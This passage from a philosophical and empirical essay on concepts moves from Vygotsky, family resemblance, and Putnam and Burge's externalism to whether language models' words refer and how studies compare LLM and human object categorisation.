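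The stories serve the same purpose for familiar words as the correction test does for "mur", but they don't require the child to make a mistake first. They are also evidence against a general stage at which children lack concepts, since the same child can go by typical features for one word and by a definition for another. Mollica and colleagues showed with a computer model that moving from features to definitions needs no new kind of thinking. Their simulated learner could consider both kinds of rule from the start, and received examples of whom people in a real family call "grandma". After three examples, its best guesses were that grandmas are outgoing, nosy or small. After thirteen, its top guess was "the speaker's parents' parents" and the correct definition ranked third. With more examples, the correct definition ranked first. Children may not learn this way, but a child who calls the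 old man a robber could lack examples rather than the ability to form concepts.

### Borderline members

Adults agree about the man with the television, but they disagree about many other cases. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. When they answered the same questions again about four weeks later, many had changed their minds about disputed items like bookends.

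These changes of mind make the disagreements harder to interpret. If a student counts bookends as furniture in March but not in April, we would hardly say she has acquired a different concept of furniture. So her disagreement with a classmate in April is weak evidence that they have different concepts. The same doubt applies to the disagreements about penguins, because Marti and colleagues repeated their questions only within a session. Their participants' consistency doesn't show that they would fall into the same groups a month later.

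In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, the psychologist James Hampton reanalysed the Princeton data and found that students were more likely to accept an item the more typical it was of its category. There were exceptions, including some items that people didn't know well. The pattern would be expected if people compare each item with a typical member and accept it when the similarity passes a threshold. On this account, two students can have the same idea of typical furniture and disagree about bookends only because their thresholds differ slightly. A model that calls bookends furniture agrees with many of the students, whereas practically nobody would agree with a model that called a cucumber furniture.

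### Family resemblance

For Vygotsky, someone with a true concept groups objects by a principle that every member satisfies. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for common features in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They took 20 members of each, from clear cases such as "chair" to doubtful ones such as "telephone", and asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. The attribute shared by all the fruit was "you eat it", which also applies to other foods, such as bread.

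The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had compared this kind of category to a family whose members resemble one another in different ways. Rosch and Mervis write the pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each letter is an attribute. Neighbouring items share an attribute, but no attribute belongs to all of them. People had rated items as more typical the more attributes they shared with the rest of their category. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. For clothing the numbers were 21 and none. The students were probably thinking of the most typical examples, which may explain why they felt sure that each category had many common features even when they couldn't name one without exceptions.

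In the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE, each item shares a feature with the next, but no feature is common to all. This is awkward for Vygotsky because a chain of blocks that he would call a complex could have the same pattern. He accepted that adults often fall back on complexes instead of applying a single principle, but a word like "furniture" may have no such principle.

The correction test also has a problem here, because removing a single object is a sign of a missing principle only when the category has one. Suppose a woman counts rugs, lamps and mirrors as furniture, and a dealer tells her that rugs don't belong. She removes rugs from her list and keeps the rest. Ben did much the same with his triangles, but he had been given evidence against his only reason for including the others. The woman may have had different reasons for including lamps than for including rugs.

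Vygotsky's defenders can reply that students who list attributes quickly may leave out an abstract principle, such as "made for carrying people or goods". Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining attribute, and they present family resemblance as a description of categories, not of how people classify. They also found that narrower categories, such as cars and chairs, have many more attributes shared by their members, and "dog" is closer to these than to "furniture". Even so, if "furniture" expresses a concept, people can have a concept without a principle that covers every case.

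### Does anybody share a concept?

Medical Xpress (2023) reported the Berkeley study as a sign that people's concepts of things as clear-cut as animals "might actually be radically different from each other". Marti and colleagues reject the extreme view that nobody shares concepts, because their participants fell into groups and answered consistently. If that view were true, a model that doesn't share our concepts would be no different from other people in that respect.

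One reply to the sceptic is that concepts can be similar without being identical. Two people may be placed in different groups even though they agree on most of the 36 questions, and the number of groups doesn't show how much their concepts differ. Similar concepts are enough for most conversations about penguins. On this view, sharing a concept is a matter of degree, and how similar the concepts must be depends on what the speakers are trying to do. This also rules out a definite count of concepts, since one person's concept may be similar to a second person's, and the second's to a third's, while the first and third differ greatly.

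Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the 1990s that explaining why two people's concepts are similar requires assuming that they share other concepts. If their concepts of a seal are similar because both include "slippery", they must already share the concept of being slippery. If their concepts of being slippery are only similar, that similarity needs explaining too. Marti and colleagues admit a version of this problem, since participants who disagreed about whether Trump is interesting may have differed over what "interesting" means. An experimenter can check whether two people call the same things slippery, but then she is relying on agreement in reference to show that their concepts of a seal are similar.

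The other reply is that people can have different beliefs about penguins without having different concepts of penguins. Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, "presumably because they haven't lifted a penguin". This sounds like ignorance about a bird they all have in mind. If this difference in belief were enough to make their concepts differ, each person could be right in her own sense, and there would be nothing to disagree about. The philosopher Tyler Burge has argued that speakers can share a concept even when one of them is wrong about what it applies to.

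Marti and colleagues note that on several theories, including those based on cognitive role, what "Trump" means depends on the features people associate with him. On such a theory, some differences in belief are also differences in concept. One way to tell which is to settle the disputed fact and see whether people still disagree about how to apply the word. Someone who thought penguins were light and then watches a keeper weigh one will say she was wrong about penguins, but will still call the bird a penguin. In the robber story, the child has already heard that the parents gave the television away. If she understood this and still calls the man a robber, she and the adult agree about what he did but disagree about what makes someone a robber. Disagreement over whether seals are graceful is harder to classify, because it can persist after two people watch the same seal swim, but the word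 they understand differently may be "graceful" rather than "seal".

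## Speakers who half understand a word: arthritis, elms and language models

Burge claims that a speaker can share a concept and still be wrong about what it applies to. He builds on the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that people can refer to things they couldn't pick out themselves. Burge added that they can think about these things with the same concepts as the experts. If both are right, sharing a concept requires so little that a language model might do it.

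### Putnam's elms and Twin Earth

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. He writes, in a passage quoted in a University of Vermont handout, that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he says "elm", he is talking about elms. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with someone like Putnam who points at an elm and says "This is a beech". He has said something false. If his word "beech" applied to whatever fitted his idea of a beech, he would have been right, because an elm fits that idea too.

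In a pseudoconcept, two different concepts have the same extension. Putnam describes the reverse case, in which his concepts of an elm and a beech are the same but the two words have different extensions. The extensions differ because foresters and botanists can tell the trees apart, and Putnam uses each word for whatever they would apply it to. He called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour.

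Putnam (1973) used such examples to argue that nothing could satisfy both of two assumptions that philosophers had usually made together. The first was that knowing the meaning of a word is just being in a certain psychological state. The second was that meaning determines extension, so that words with the same meaning must apply to the same things.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet like Earth in every respect but one. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water, but it is a different chemical, which Putnam calls XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth before anyone knows any chemistry, and he has a double on Twin Earth. Both say "water" and believe the same things about it, such as that it falls as rain and quenches thirst. But Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his double's applies to XYZ. If a traveller brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be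 wrong, though he couldn't find out.

Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars can't be exact duplicates, but this is easily fixed by choosing a substance that people don't have inside them. A more serious dispute is about the role of experts. *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* argues that a speaker who learns a word for a natural kind fixes its extension without their help. On this view, the word applies to anything with the same underlying structure as typical examples, and she needs experts only to recognise which things have that structure. This is plausible for someone who learned "elm" while standing next to one, but less so for someone who has only read the word. It also doesn't work well for "arthritis", which doctors apply to many diseases with different causes.

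### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Burge presented his argument in a 1979 paper, "Individualism and the Mental". It concerns an unnamed patient, whom Segal calls Alf in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*.

Burge begins with an ordinary mistake about arthritis. Alf has had the disease for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is painful and that his wrists and fingers are worse than his ankles. When his thigh hurts, he tells his doctor he fears that his arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind*, Alf then gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

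Burge then imagines Alf in a different community. Alf's body and experiences are the same as in the first case, from birth until he walks into the surgery. But the doctors and well-informed laypeople around him apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatic ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. Alf has never come across anything that would reveal this.

The last step is to say what Alf believes in the imagined community, where nobody has picked out arthritis as a separate family of diseases or taught Alf to think of it as one. Course notes from MIT quote Burge's verdict that the patient "lacks some—probably all" of the beliefs we would normally report with the word "arthritis". Alf fears instead that he has a broader ailment, which philosophers sometimes call "tharthritis", and he may well be right.

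Alf therefore has a false belief in one community and a different, possibly true belief in the other, although his body and experience are the same in both. The difference must come from how other people use the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* uses the name "social externalism" for the view that what we believe and intend depends on the norms of the society around us.

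The argument depends on the real Alf believing that he has arthritis in his thigh. His reaction to the doctor supports this. If Alf had been using a private concept that covered ailments of the thigh, the doctor would only have taught him some vocabulary, and he could have replied that he was right in his own sense of the word. Instead he accepts that he was wrong. The doctor also contradicts him, which she could not do if they were thinking about different ailments. Burge therefore holds that Alf shares the doctor's concept of arthritis but understands it incompletely.

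A sceptic can reply that Alf was wrong only about the English word. But he could also have been wrong about the disease, since when he lay awake worrying, he was worrying about his leg. The sceptic's better point is that "he believes that arthritis is painful" does little to help us predict what Alf will do when his calf aches, unless we add that he thinks arthritis can occur anywhere.

Burge treats Alf's mistake as one about what arthritis is by definition, but this can also be questioned. If doctors had discovered that the disease happens to affect only joints, Alf would be like the people who had never lifted a penguin and misjudged its weight. Even someone who thinks concepts depend on the individual could then accept that Alf had the ordinary concept and lacked a fact. Burge's argument has its full force only when the mistake is about what makes something count as arthritis.

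Burge's conclusion goes further than Putnam's. Putnam kept his concept of an elm fixed and let the extension vary, and he concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to the Notre Dame review, Burge showed that this is misleading. The two Oscars differ in what they think as well as in what their words apply to. On this view, meanings are in the head, but the outside world helps determine which ones.

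### From the patient to the child

Burge's reasoning extends easily to children. Suppose a 4-year-old girl groups dogs by their resemblance to one another and has no principle that covers them all. Adults in her town use "dog" only for dogs. In another town, her exact double hears the word applied to the same animals, but adults there also use it for foxes, which neither girl has seen. When they see their first fox, both girls say "dog". The first girl is wrong and her double is right. If Burge's argument works for Alf, the first girl has her parents' concept of a dog and has misapplied it.

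On this view, a child with a pseudoconcept might have shared the adult's concept all along. As she grew up, her understanding of that concept would improve, whereas Vygotsky thought the concept itself changed.

Burge himself thought that some misunderstandings are too great for this generosity. If a man used "orangutan" for a fruit drink, we would hardly say he believed he had drunk orangutans for breakfast. A toddler who says *kva* for ducks, milk and coins may be a similar case. Burge gives no rule for where to draw the line, and a pseudoconcept is a hard case because the child's uses of the word look so correct.

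How a person accepts correction also matters. Alf responds to the doctor much as Anna did to the green triangle, by dropping the idea behind his mistake. A patient who responded like Ben would agree that the pain in his thigh wasn't arthritis, then ask whether the pain in his calf might be. He would defer to the doctor about each pain but learn nothing about arthritis. If deference only requires a speaker to accept such verdicts, this patient, like Alf, has the doctor's concept.

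### Do a model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a pair of cases from Putnam. In one, ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke had never heard of Peano before reading that sentence, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of someone else. The name in his message still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

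A language model trained on the sentence Luke read may also produce it. People who deny that the model's words refer usually argue that it has only ever received strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about that, but point out that the strings also have histories. People wrote them while talking about Peano, apples or water, and Luke's case shows that a speaker's words can refer because of such a history even if the speaker doesn't know it. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether it does, but they say models at least look much closer to Luke than to the ants.

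Mandelkern and Linzen consider two further possible requirements for membership. The first is that a speaker must draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to meet this requirement, since connections between words are what they learn best. The second is that a speaker must intend to use the word as others do. They reject any version of this that requires explicit thoughts about reference, because most people never have such thoughts. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to conform to the community's use, of a kind a small child could have. They leave open whether models have this intention, and warn against requiring more of models than of children.

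Their last example is Izzy, whom someone has kept in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano. The case shows that a text-only connection doesn't rule out reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because we imagine Izzy as having a human mind and wanting to get out.

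Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied in 2024 with an "internalist rejoinder". They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as "Peano", but object to generalising from it to reference in language models as a whole. Internalists, who look for meaning inside the speaker's mind, have long doubted that most words attach to things as names do. For example, a library can own three copies of one book, or three books that weigh two kilos, so it is not clear which object in the world "book" picks out. If internalists are right, a model can't inherit the reference of a word like "book" from the word's history, as it might with "Peano".

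Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about every word, they have shown only that the words refer. They explicitly set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Showing that the model shares a concept with us also requires Burge's argument, which is about what someone believes, such as Alf's beliefs about his leg. The history of a model's words can't establish whether the model has beliefs at all.

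### What a model is for

Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2021 argument that externalism helps chatbots but not pure language models. On this argument, what a system needs to represent depends on its job. A medical chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with a patient, so it needs internal states that stand for rashes, and these states are accurate or inaccurate depending on the patient's skin. A system whose only job is to continue a text needs states that stand for words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered 64% of the questions in a trivia test, but it could have done so by tracking which sentences are common. It could correctly continue a sentence about King John, for example, without representing him.

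Once the chatbot can represent rashes, social externalism can explain how it also represents tattoos. If a patient describes a mark from a felt-tip pen and the chatbot calls it a tattoo, the patient will object, and a well-designed chatbot will change how it uses the word. It then defers to competent speakers much as Alf defers to his doctor. The chatbot can do this without having skin, just as Alf could defer without ever having examined a joint.

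Chatbots have since become hard to distinguish from language models, because most are now language models with further training on people's ratings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) base one of their two arguments on this further training. They ask how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about anything in the world without people interpreting them. They distinguish five meanings researchers have given "grounding" and argue that only one, a connection to the things referred to, bears on this question.

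When a model learns from ratings to give accurate answers, training favours internal states that respond to how things are, because they lead to better-rated answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states acquire the function of tracking facts, and that what the model writes is about the world when these states help to produce it. They also argue that text prediction alone can sometimes favour such states, in limited domains. For instance, researchers were able to reconstruct the position on an Othello board from the internal states of a network trained only on lists of moves in the game.

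The argument from ratings raises the same problem as the pseudoconcept. Raters reward answers they believe, and most of these are true, so a state that tracks what raters believe would do as well in training as one that tracks the truth. Philosophers have had the same dispute about frogs, which snap at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves past. They still disagree about whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark things, but they agree that it represents something outside the frog.

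Coelho Mollo and Millière don't go as far as saying that models understand language or know what their words mean. They also hold that giving a model images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A picture reaches the model as another list of numbers, so it raises the same problem as text.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny all of this. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions.

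Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about the equipment, which would make her statement true. Most people, however, would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could mean countless things under different conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. The speaker's intentions settle which conventions are in force.

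On their account, deference also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, wrote that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. A word's history is therefore not enough for deference, since the aardvark's owner and a student of French history got the name from the same source.

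For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker has an implicit intention when her internal representations guide what she says. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and the one she used in her thought explains why she spoke. Speakers don't need to think about conventions to have such intentions, so a child can have them.

They give several reasons why a model can't. Its input arrives in pieces that often don't correspond to meaningful units. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing about it indicates that it is dealing with language. Its training rewards prediction, so any intentions it has would be intentions to predict the next piece. The letters "bat" turn into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket.

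The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because a word's list is the same in every context only when the word enters the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that training encourages models to produce lists that vary with the context, and van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, cites work that recovered the different senses of ambiguous words from these lists. A model can therefore have one internal state for the bat in a cave and another for the bat in a pavilion, and the state affects what it writes next. This is at least part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita.

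They can answer that a list of numbers has no meaning of its own, however much it varies, but neither does a pattern of activity in Sita's nerve cells. Something must make one of her concepts a concept of animals. If it is her contact with animals, the argument depends on grounding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have offered an account of how models get that. If it is her place in a community, the argument depends on Burge's view that a speaker's community helps determine which concepts she has.

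Some externalists reject the requirement of deference. Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that speakers can share content without deferring to anyone, and that the requirement is left over from the older idea that reference depends on what is in the speaker's mind. Cappelen had earlier proposed, with Josh Dever, that a system's word can denote the main causal source of the information associated with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, if the main source for "Muhammad" in the training text is the boxer Muhammad Ali, then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score has told him about the boxer. A purely causal account does seem too crude here, since the conversation has nothing to do with boxing.

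A different proposal compares models with photocopiers. A photocopied book means what its author meant, though the machine intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's output can have derived meaning in a similar way, because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar and statistics as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would have the same parameters as one trained on English and produce the same strings. They conclude that the statistics shape the model and that intelligibility makes no difference.

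The example may count against the photocopier proposal, but an externalist can accept it. Two identical systems in different communities produce the same strings with different meanings. Putnam described Oscar and his double in the same way, and nobody concludes that Oscar's word "water" is meaningless.

If the outputs of models are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the text an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and true.

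Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that having intentions is the wrong test of whether something speaks. He accepts that models have no beliefs or intentions. But when a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", people can infer that Paris is in France, challenge the answer and plan a journey around it. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit communicates without any elaborate intentions, and a passer-by can learn from a note saying "It's raining" scribbled absent-mindedly. The two-year-old counts against philosophers who require a speaker to intend that others recognise her intentions, but not against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require implicit intentions that a two-year-old can have. The note is a better example, though they could say that the passer-by supplies its meaning.

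Leighton also distinguishes between responding to norms and owning them. On this view, a model adjusts what it says when someone corrects it, but it doesn't treat its claims as commitments it has to answer for. Alf also changes his usage, but we were persuaded that he shared the doctor's concept because he accepted that he had been wrong. A model can write "You're right, I was mistaken", as Alf would, but the two sides disagree about whether it has then admitted anything.

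### Does it matter who has "the" concept?

Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*, think much of this dispute is unnecessary. They propose building simulated agents in simulated worlds, where researchers can see what is in the world and what is in each agent's mind. They describe a hypothetical case involving coyotes.

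Two children, Abby and Billy, hear coyotes howling at night. Each infers that there is an unfamiliar kind of creature outside and starts a mental file on it. The next day Abby and her grandmother see coyotes at a desert zoo. Abby doesn't connect them with the howling, so she starts another file, for what she takes to be a sweet kind of dog. A week later she sees wolves on television and adds them to the zoo file. Meanwhile her grandmother tells Carol, a woman in Paris, that she saw a coyote at the desert zoo. Carol starts a file that contains only the name and the fact that such things live in the desert.

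Abby has two files for one kind of animal, and one of these files also covers a second kind. Carol has almost nothing on file, but she can ask Granny whether coyotes are animals. Oved and colleagues see "no added value" in deciding whether Carol has the concept of a coyote. They think that once we have listed everyone's files, what they contain, which animals they came from and how well the speakers coordinate, there is nothing left to find out. They would keep the individual representations in people's heads and give up the idea of a single concept that several people can have.

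Such a description covers most of what we would want to know about Alf. He has a file labelled "arthritis" that came from talking to doctors, and it contains a false entry, which he deletes when his doctor corrects him. Burge and his critics could agree on all this and still disagree about whether Alf shares the doctor's concept.

But the proposal has drawbacks. It works best when we can see everything, including what is in a speaker's files, as we can in a simulation but not in ordinary life with someone like Alf. We say that Alf and the doctor share a concept partly to explain why her remark about arthritis answers his worry about his thigh. Oved and colleagues drop shared concepts but keep reference, so they can say that both files concern the same disease. They then need to explain what makes Alf's file concern arthritis and not tharthritis, which was Burge's question.

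Oved and colleagues give up shared concepts, but they still deny that language models represent anything, even models that take images, because a model doesn't treat its input as coming from a world outside it. On their view, a brain in a vat would represent things if it tried to explain its sensations by an external world. Van Dijk is less strict. We attribute understanding to other people because it helps us predict what they will do, and he thinks we should ask when attributing it to a model would be useful in the same way.

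### What Burge and Vygotsky each ask

Burge asks what a person is thinking about and whose use of the word decides whether she is right. Vygotsky asks how she groups those things. Alf does well by Burge's standard but badly by Vygotsky's, because he groups aches and stiffness together, whereas the doctor groups inflamed joints. These verdicts are compatible, since Burge could accept the results of the block experiments and Vygotsky insisted that the child and the adult mean the same objects. Much of the disagreement is about whether "sharing a concept" means thinking about the same things or grouping them in the same way.

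A model could defer to experts about a word without grouping cases as they do, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine a hospital chatbot that learned "arthritis" from medical writing, uses it with doctors every day and gives up any use they reject. Suppose it judges new patients by their age and complaints of stiffness, because these usually accompany the word in its training text. It would then wrongly judge that a stiff old man with healthy joints has arthritis. If deference is enough for sharing a concept, the chatbot shares the doctors' concept even though it groups patients differently.

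A network could be trained on scans alone, with no words. If it identified inflamed joints by the inflammation, even in a six-year-old, it would group cases as a rheumatologist does. But it would belong to no linguistic community and defer to nobody, so Burge's argument about Alf would give us no reason to credit it with the doctor's concept.

The two questions also call for different experiments. An experimenter can test whether a model defers by correcting its use of a word, but she has to include some false corrections. Chatbots often give way to users who are wrong, and a model that accepts every correction is deferring to the last person who spoke, whereas Alf was deferring to medical experts. She should also check whether the correction lasts, because many chatbots lose it when the conversation ends, while Alf remembers that arthritis is a disease of the joints. To test how the model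 groups things, she has to give it cases that nobody has classified for it, so that it can't answer by deferring.

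## Language models that group objects as people do

Psychologists can find out how someone groups things without using any category word. They show the person three objects, such as an aardvark, a zucchini and a trombone, and ask which is least like the other two. Researchers have put millions of these questions to language models, and the answers resemble people's in many ways. The models are unlikely to have copied these answers from people's writing, since people rarely write about such unrelated objects together.

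### Choosing the odd one out

The third object affects which features people use to compare the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), someone might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they may pair the milk with the wine instead. An experimenter can put each object in many different trios to learn which features someone uses to compare it with others.

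Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared people's choices with those of two models. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but both models are older. Its 1,854 common objects can form about 1.06 billion trios, too many to test, so the researchers used 4.7 million choices (0.44% of the possible number) that 12,340 people had already made online from photographs, and gave the models the same trios. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so it received each object's name and a short description.

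Random guessing will match a person's choice a third of the time. The researchers estimate that even the best possible prediction would match one person's choice only about 67.2% of the time, because people disagree about similarity, as they did about penguins.

To find the features behind the choices, Du and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each object a score of zero or more on each of a number of dimensions. Two objects are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. To measure this, the model multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results, which is written xᵢ·xⱼ. The probability that objects i and j go together, leaving k as the odd one out, is then

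exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "drink". A tomato scores 1 on food and 0 on drink, milk scores 1 and 1, wine scores 1 and 2, and a table scores 0 on both. When the three objects are a tomato, milk and a table, the result is 1 for tomato and milk and 0 for the other two pairs, so tomato and milk go together with a probability of 58%. If wine replaces the table, the result is 3 for milk and wine and 1 for each of the other pairs. The probability then falls to 11% for tomato and milk, and is 79% for milk and wine.

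A computer adjusts the scores to predict the actual choices as well as possible while keeping most scores close to zero. The researchers don't decide in advance what the dimensions mean. Afterwards, they look at the objects that score highest on each dimension and give it a label, such as "animal-related".

### Dimensions that models and people share

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that an earlier study had found in people, so the equal number is not evidence of similarity. The content of the dimensions is more informative. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. For ChatGPT-3.5, 31 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. The researchers call correlations above 0.4 strong, but at 0.4 the scores on one dimension account for only 16% of the variation in the other.

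People also had dimensions for red, black and white, and for shapes such as tubes. Neither model had a dimension for red or black. The models instead had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. In some cases, people chose by colour while ChatGPT-3.5 chose by whether the objects were protective.

ChatGPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because people saw a particular red object, while the model was given a general description that might not mention colour. Gemini was given the same photographs as people and still had no dimension for red. This shows that Gemini seldom used the difference between red and green when choosing, though it may have been able to tell them apart. Du and colleagues think a prompt emphasising a feature such as "red" can bring a model's choices closer to people's.

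The study also reports accuracies of 56.7% for ChatGPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people. Each figure measures how well the dimensions fitted to one group of choices predict other choices from the same source, not how often that source agrees with people. A model that compared objects completely unlike the way people do could score just as well if it was consistent.

To compare models with people directly, Du and colleagues tested every possible trio of 48 of the objects. They calculated how often each pair was grouped together and correlated the models' results with people's. The correlation was 0.51 for Llama 3.1, a text-only model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a model of similar size that also takes images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of a larger Llama model to predict people's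 choices. The predictions fell short of the human ceiling and differed from people's choices mainly on visual dimensions. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, which used materials instead of objects, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same choice as people on 47% of trios.

These results show more than agreement in reference. If a model pairs penguins with the same animals that most people do, its answers match theirs on more than which animals are called penguins.

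But the task doesn't distinguish grouping by a principle from grouping by a series of likenesses. A child who thinks in Vygotsky's complexes also groups objects by resemblance, so she might do well at choosing the odd one out. Ben, who defended his remaining triangles after learning that one of them was a lag, would have no trouble with it. Agreement with people on this task is good evidence that a model notices the likenesses they notice, but little evidence about whether it would give up a rule when one case goes against it.

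How well a model agrees with people can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring how someone relates a set of objects: listing their features, judging them in trios and rating pairs for similarity. People's answers produced much the same structure with all three. The language model's feature lists accounted for 78% to 89% of the variation in the three human measures, and its trio judgments for 69% to 82%, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14% to 51%. A single task is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a model groups objects as people do, because an experimenter using only pair ratings would have found much less agreement than one using only feature lists. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones may be more consistent.

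### Belonging to a category and being typical of it

A robin and a penguin are both birds, but people consider the robin a much better example. A model could classify both correctly without representing the robin as more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on both category membership and typicality. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg.

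The researchers looked at the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words, instead of asking the models questions. A computer can sort items into groups with similar embeddings. The researchers compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the two ways of grouping match exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

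The models scored about 0.45 on average with the embeddings that words have when they enter the network, and about 0.55 at the layer where the match was best. The score measures how well an item's human category can be predicted from its group in the model, after correcting for chance, so it is not the percentage of items grouped correctly. A score of 0.55 is far above chance and far below a perfect match. BERT, a small model from 2018 with 340 million adjustable numbers, reached 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears with, came close to the best results of much newer models. Broad categories therefore seem to be easy to learn from which words occur together.

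To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name. If a model represents typical birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. They ranked the items by closeness and correlated the ranking with people's typicality ratings. Most models scored below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. BERT scored highest among the language models they discuss, at 0.38. The layers that separated categories best matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

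If this is right, the models roughly agree with people about which things are birds but hardly at all about which are good examples. But the distance between two embeddings is an indirect measure of typicality. "Robin" may be far from "bird" because it is also a person's name, for example. Du and colleagues found that such distances can make a model look less like people than its answers do. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation with human similarity judgments was 0.70 when they used its choices and 0.42 when they used distances between its embeddings, though for Llama 3.1 there was little difference (0.51 and 0.49). Shani and colleagues also couldn't test models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their developers don't release the embeddings. Their results therefore don't show how well a model would do if asked directly whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird.

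Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress categories more efficiently than people, at the cost of nuance. They scored each way of grouping the items by adding the information needed to specify an item's group to a measure of the spread within each group. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, but part of this advantage is built into the comparison. The researchers measured spread using the items' embeddings, and a computer had formed the models' groups by putting items with similar embeddings together. People formed their categories for other reasons, so those categories could hardly have scored as well.

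### Sight, smell and movement

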